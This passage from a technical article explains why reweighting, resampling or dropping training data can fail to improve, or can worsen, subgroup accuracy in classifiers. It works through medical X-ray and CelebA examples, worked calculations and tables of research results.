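Of the 75 patients with a shadow, 50 are sick, so the best model predicts a risk of two thirds for all 75 and zero for everyone else. Half of each group is sick, but the average predicted risk is 67% in group A and 33% in group B. If the model labels everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as sick, it correctly classifies all of group B but only half of group A.

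Changing the mix would not help group A, because within that group a shadow is unrelated to sickness. Yet healthy members of the two groups look completely different, so under the latent separation hypothesis, group A's share should matter.

In the digit experiment, the digit was still visible to the network. The network probably failed because one noise colour appeared with only one label in training, so it learned to ignore the digit whenever that colour was present. Schrouff and colleagues markedly improved worst-group accuracy by adding a penalty that made the predictions unrelated to the attribute among examples with the same label.

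Balancing fails on the review task for a different reason. A review's text affects whether readers find it helpful, whereas in the X-ray task the disease affects the image. Balancing the reviews can therefore create a relationship between the text and the type of product that wasn't there before. Suppose that half of the book reviews and half of the film reviews are well written. Readers find 90% of the well-written book reviews and 50% of the badly written ones helpful. For films, the figures are 50% and 10%. Weighting the data so that half of the reviews of each kind are helpful lowers the share of well-written reviews to 40% for books and raises it to 60% for films.

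Even when the data meet both conditions, the final classifier needs a representation that lets it use the label's features without the attribute's. Pre-training may help. On a balanced set of 4,096 celebrity photographs, a network identifying blond hair had a worst-group accuracy of 67.4% without pre-training and 72.6% with it, though scores varied between runs by about as much as this difference. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another confounder explains why the worst group was still far behind.

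### Why weights can lose their effect

This analysis assumes that training finds the best model for the balanced data. This assumption may fail for a large network, because it can learn to classify every training example correctly. Once it does, the weights on the examples may have almost no effect on the final model.

Logistic regression shows why. It multiplies an example's features, x, by a list of coefficients, w, and minimises the average of

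log(1 + e^(−y · w·x))

where y is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. If some choice of w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss on all of them. Training therefore never reaches a minimum, and the coefficients keep growing.

Once they are large, the loss on an example is about e^(−c·m), where c is the length of w and m is the example's distance from the decision boundary. Giving the example a weight of q changes its loss to

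q · e^(−c·m) = e^(−c · (m − ln(q)/c))

A weight of 5 thus has the same effect as moving the example 1.6/c closer to the boundary, and this distance approaches zero as c grows.

Suppose that, on some scale, the highest-scoring healthy patient is at 0 and the lowest-scoring sick patient is at 1. Without weights, the best boundary is at 0.5. Giving the sick patient a weight of 5 moves the boundary to 0.42 when c is 10, but only to 0.492 when c is 100 and 0.499 when c is 1,000. With enough training, the boundary ends up at the maximum-margin classifier, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, whatever their weights.

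Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weights of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the training data they had no clear relationship to how many test images the network classified as dogs. Discarding images of one class had a lasting effect, which weighting failed to undo.

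*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts a number. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients. If there are more coefficients than examples, and no input is a linear combination of the others, only one set of coefficients reachable this way fits every example exactly. Training therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights. Ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all converged on the same coefficients in a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and a 1.

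Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks that predict numbers. For wide networks that classify, the proof requires a small penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values. A larger penalty can preserve the effect of the weights, but only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. According to the theory, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so they suggest adding data or starting from a better pre-trained model.

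Engineers often stop training long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights lasted for more than 100 passes through the data, whereas fine-tuning usually takes three or four. The theory is also less relevant to last-layer fine-tuning. A layer with about a thousand parameters, like the one Alloula and colleagues trained on 16,000 X-rays, would almost certainly misclassify some of its training images, so reweighting would still have an effect.

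The vanishing effect of weights can therefore explain why reweighting fails when new examples would help, but not why accuracy stays flat when a group's allocation changes, since changing the allocation changes the examples themselves.

### Why dropping examples can work better

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains how dropping examples can improve accuracy. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples, which are the ones nearest to it. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, so dropping some of the data can move the boundary.

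Suppose a training set has 10,000 healthy patients and 100 sick ones. Their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −4 for healthy patients and 4 for sick ones. The highest healthy score will typically be about 3.7 above the healthy average, but the lowest sick score only about 2.3 below the sick average. A boundary halfway between these two scores would be at 0.7 instead of the ideal 0, and the model would miss about 48 in 100,000 new sick patients. Dropping all but 100 of the healthy patients would bring the boundary close to 0, and the model would then miss about 3 in 100,000.

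Reweighting would not fix this, because it does not change the extreme scores. Dropping data would also not help if the scores had a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, because both samples would reach almost to the limit. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for rare groups within equally common classes, where the extreme examples of the larger groups tilt the boundary.

These results concern linear classifiers that fit all their training data. A network that also has to learn its features may lose more from having fewer examples, which would be consistent with the weak results of dropping data on MultiNLI, a sentence-pair benchmark.

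### Groups with different disease rates

Reweighting can also shift errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated this with the same weights that Schrouff and colleagues used. In one of their scenarios, group A makes up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members have a disease, compared with 10% of group B. For 10,000 people, the weights would be:

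| | Actual number | Number if group and disease were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, sick | 270 | 214 | 0.79 |
| Group A, healthy | 1,730 | 1,786 | 1.03 |
| Group B, sick | 800 | 856 | 1.07 |
| Group B, healthy | 7,200 | 7,144 | 0.99 |

Group A still makes up 20% of the weighted data. The weights change only the disease's apparent prevalence, which is now 10.7% in both groups.

In a logistic regression that includes group membership, this moves each group's predictions towards the overall disease rate. For group A, the logarithm of the odds changes by

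ln(0.107 / 0.893) − ln(0.135 / 0.865) = −0.26

which reduces the odds by 23%. Someone with a predicted risk of 55% would drop to 48%, and a model with a threshold of 50% would now classify that person as healthy.

Ionescu and colleagues repeated each scenario 3,000 times, with 7,000 people for training and 3,000 for testing. The table gives the results for whichever group had the higher disease rate.

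| Size of that group | Change in log-odds | Increase in share of cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowed gap due to this increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

A minority is affected most because the overall disease rate is close to the majority's. In group A, the 20% minority, the model missed 30.7% of cases without reweighting and 36.8% with it. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that apparent progress came from missing more cases in group A.

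Group A also benefited somewhat, because the model gave 72 fewer false alarms per 10,000 members. It gave 154 fewer positive results in total, and the other 82 were real cases.

The researchers found the same pattern for a higher-rate minority with six types of classifier, including a neural network. Reweighting increased missed cases by 3.9 to 6.2 points and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. An engineer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would usually conclude that reweighting had worked. The exception was the decision tree, which had almost no gap in this scenario until reweighting created one of 4.3 points.

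Latent separation is not needed to explain these results. Apart from group membership itself, the simulated features had the same distribution in both groups and affected disease risk in the same way. The effect on real data could be smaller or less predictable, because the simulated models received group membership directly, while an X-ray model would have to infer it from the image.

The simulation also assumes that the labels are correct. If doctors had failed to diagnose many cases in a minority, its recorded disease rate would be too low, and reweighting could partly correct the error. When the aim is to equalise the share of cases missed in each group, Ionescu and colleagues suggest considering separate decision thresholds for the groups instead of reweighting.

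### Groups whose task is harder

Equal shares may also be the wrong target if the task is harder for one group. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) call a group's task harder if a model does worse on that group after training on equal numbers from each group. They first tested this on artificial data for men and women, giving a growing fraction of the women wrong labels at random. When all the labels were right, equal shares were best. The more labels they flipped, the more women the training set needed to maximise overall accuracy and to minimise the gap between the groups. This makes sense, because random errors average out over many examples.

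They then fine-tuned pre-trained networks on two real datasets while varying the share of men in steps of ten percentage points. They kept the label equally common in both sexes, so differences in label rates cannot explain the results.

| Task | Harder group | Best share of that group |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in CelebA photographs | Men | 80% |
| Lung opacity in CheXpert X-rays | Women | 60% |

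In CelebA, training on a set with 80% men instead of a balanced one narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by about 0.45 points. If half of the test images were of men, accuracy rose by about two points for men and fell by about one point for women. In CheXpert, accuracy was already similar for the two sexes with equal shares, so there was less to gain. Picking the best of several shares after seeing the results may also exaggerate the benefit.

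These results fit the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, in which a group with a larger own-group term should get a larger share of the training data. But a group can also have a higher error floor, for example because breast tissue obscures part of women's X-rays, and then extra images would not help. An engineer can't tell from low accuracy after balanced training which kind of difficulty a group has, and would have to try a larger share to find out.

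The task can also be easier for a rare group. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) note that people with poor access to healthcare tend to seek help later, when their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect. This might be one reason the models in *FairLLaVA* usually did best on Black patients, despite their smaller numbers.

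Claucich and colleagues also improved accuracy without changing the data, by training up to 20 copies of a network from different random starting points and combining their predictions. When men made up 80% of the CelebA training set, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women.

### Groups that miss the cause

An engineer may notice a gap between two groups and balance the data by those groups, even though something else causes the gap. Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested the effect of doing this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025). They based the experiment on the chest-drain findings, several months before some of them proposed the latent separation hypothesis.

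In their X-ray dataset, a pacemaker predicted fluid around the lungs in the training images but not in the test images. This shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of training images from one sex and 80% from the other. A model that relied on pacemakers would therefore seem to work better for one sex, although sex was not the cause. The researchers built three other datasets in the same way, from handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

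The table shows average results across the four datasets for two methods that reweight or resample groups. "Sex" and "pacemaker" stand for the corresponding attributes in the other datasets.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy on the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
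| Pacemaker, sex and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The best way to narrow the gap between the sexes was therefore to include the pacemaker when defining the groups. Grouping by sex without it did not help. Knowing the right attribute mattered more than recording it perfectly, since grouping by pacemaker and label still gave 74.1% when the researchers corrupted half of the group labels.

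Alloula and colleagues also tried two methods that change the model, such as giving each group its own final classifier. Across all four methods and datasets, using sex alone to define the groups lowered test AUC in 10 of 16 experiments. This is weaker evidence against balancing than it sounds, because the sexes were already equally common in the training data and had equal label rates, so resampling by sex left the mix unchanged. Using random groups was generally harmful too, so the losses probably came from side effects of the methods, not from making the groups more equal.

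In other datasets, balancing one variable can make another less balanced. Suppose a training set has 100 sick patients, all women, and 300 healthy patients, 100 of them women, so half of all the patients are women. If an engineer randomly drops 200 healthy patients to equalise the classes, about 67% of the remaining patients will be women. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this happens when a group makes up at least half of the data and a larger share of the rarer class than of the more common one.

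### Predictions

Several of these explanations can be true of the same dataset, but they predict different effects from changing the data. The table lists each prediction for accuracy on a group, A. Doubling means adding new examples of A that resemble the existing ones, and removing means replacing A's examples with the same number from other groups. Engineers should measure AUC as well as missed cases, because differences in disease rates can affect one without the other.

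| If this is true of group A | Double A's data | Reweight A's data | Remove A's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its latent representations overlap with other groups' | Same gain as from anyone else's data | Little change | Little change |
| Its latent representations are far from other groups' | Larger gain than from anyone else's data | Gain | Loss |
| Membership of A is a shortcut to the label | Little gain, because the shortcut remains | Gain if the weights remove the shortcut and no other is left | Possible gain, because the model can no longer learn the shortcut |
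| The network fits every training example | Gain if the new examples move the boundary | Early gain that fades with long training | Change only if A's examples were near the boundary |
| A has a higher disease rate | Fewer missed cases if the model cannot identify A's members | More missed cases if the weights equalise disease rates | More missed cases |
| A's training labels are noisier | Gain, as errors average out | Smaller gain than from new data | Loss if A needs its own examples |
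| A's inputs lack the necessary information | Little gain | Little gain | Little change |
| A's lower accuracy has a cause unrelated to its share | No special gain | No gain, possibly a small loss | Little change |
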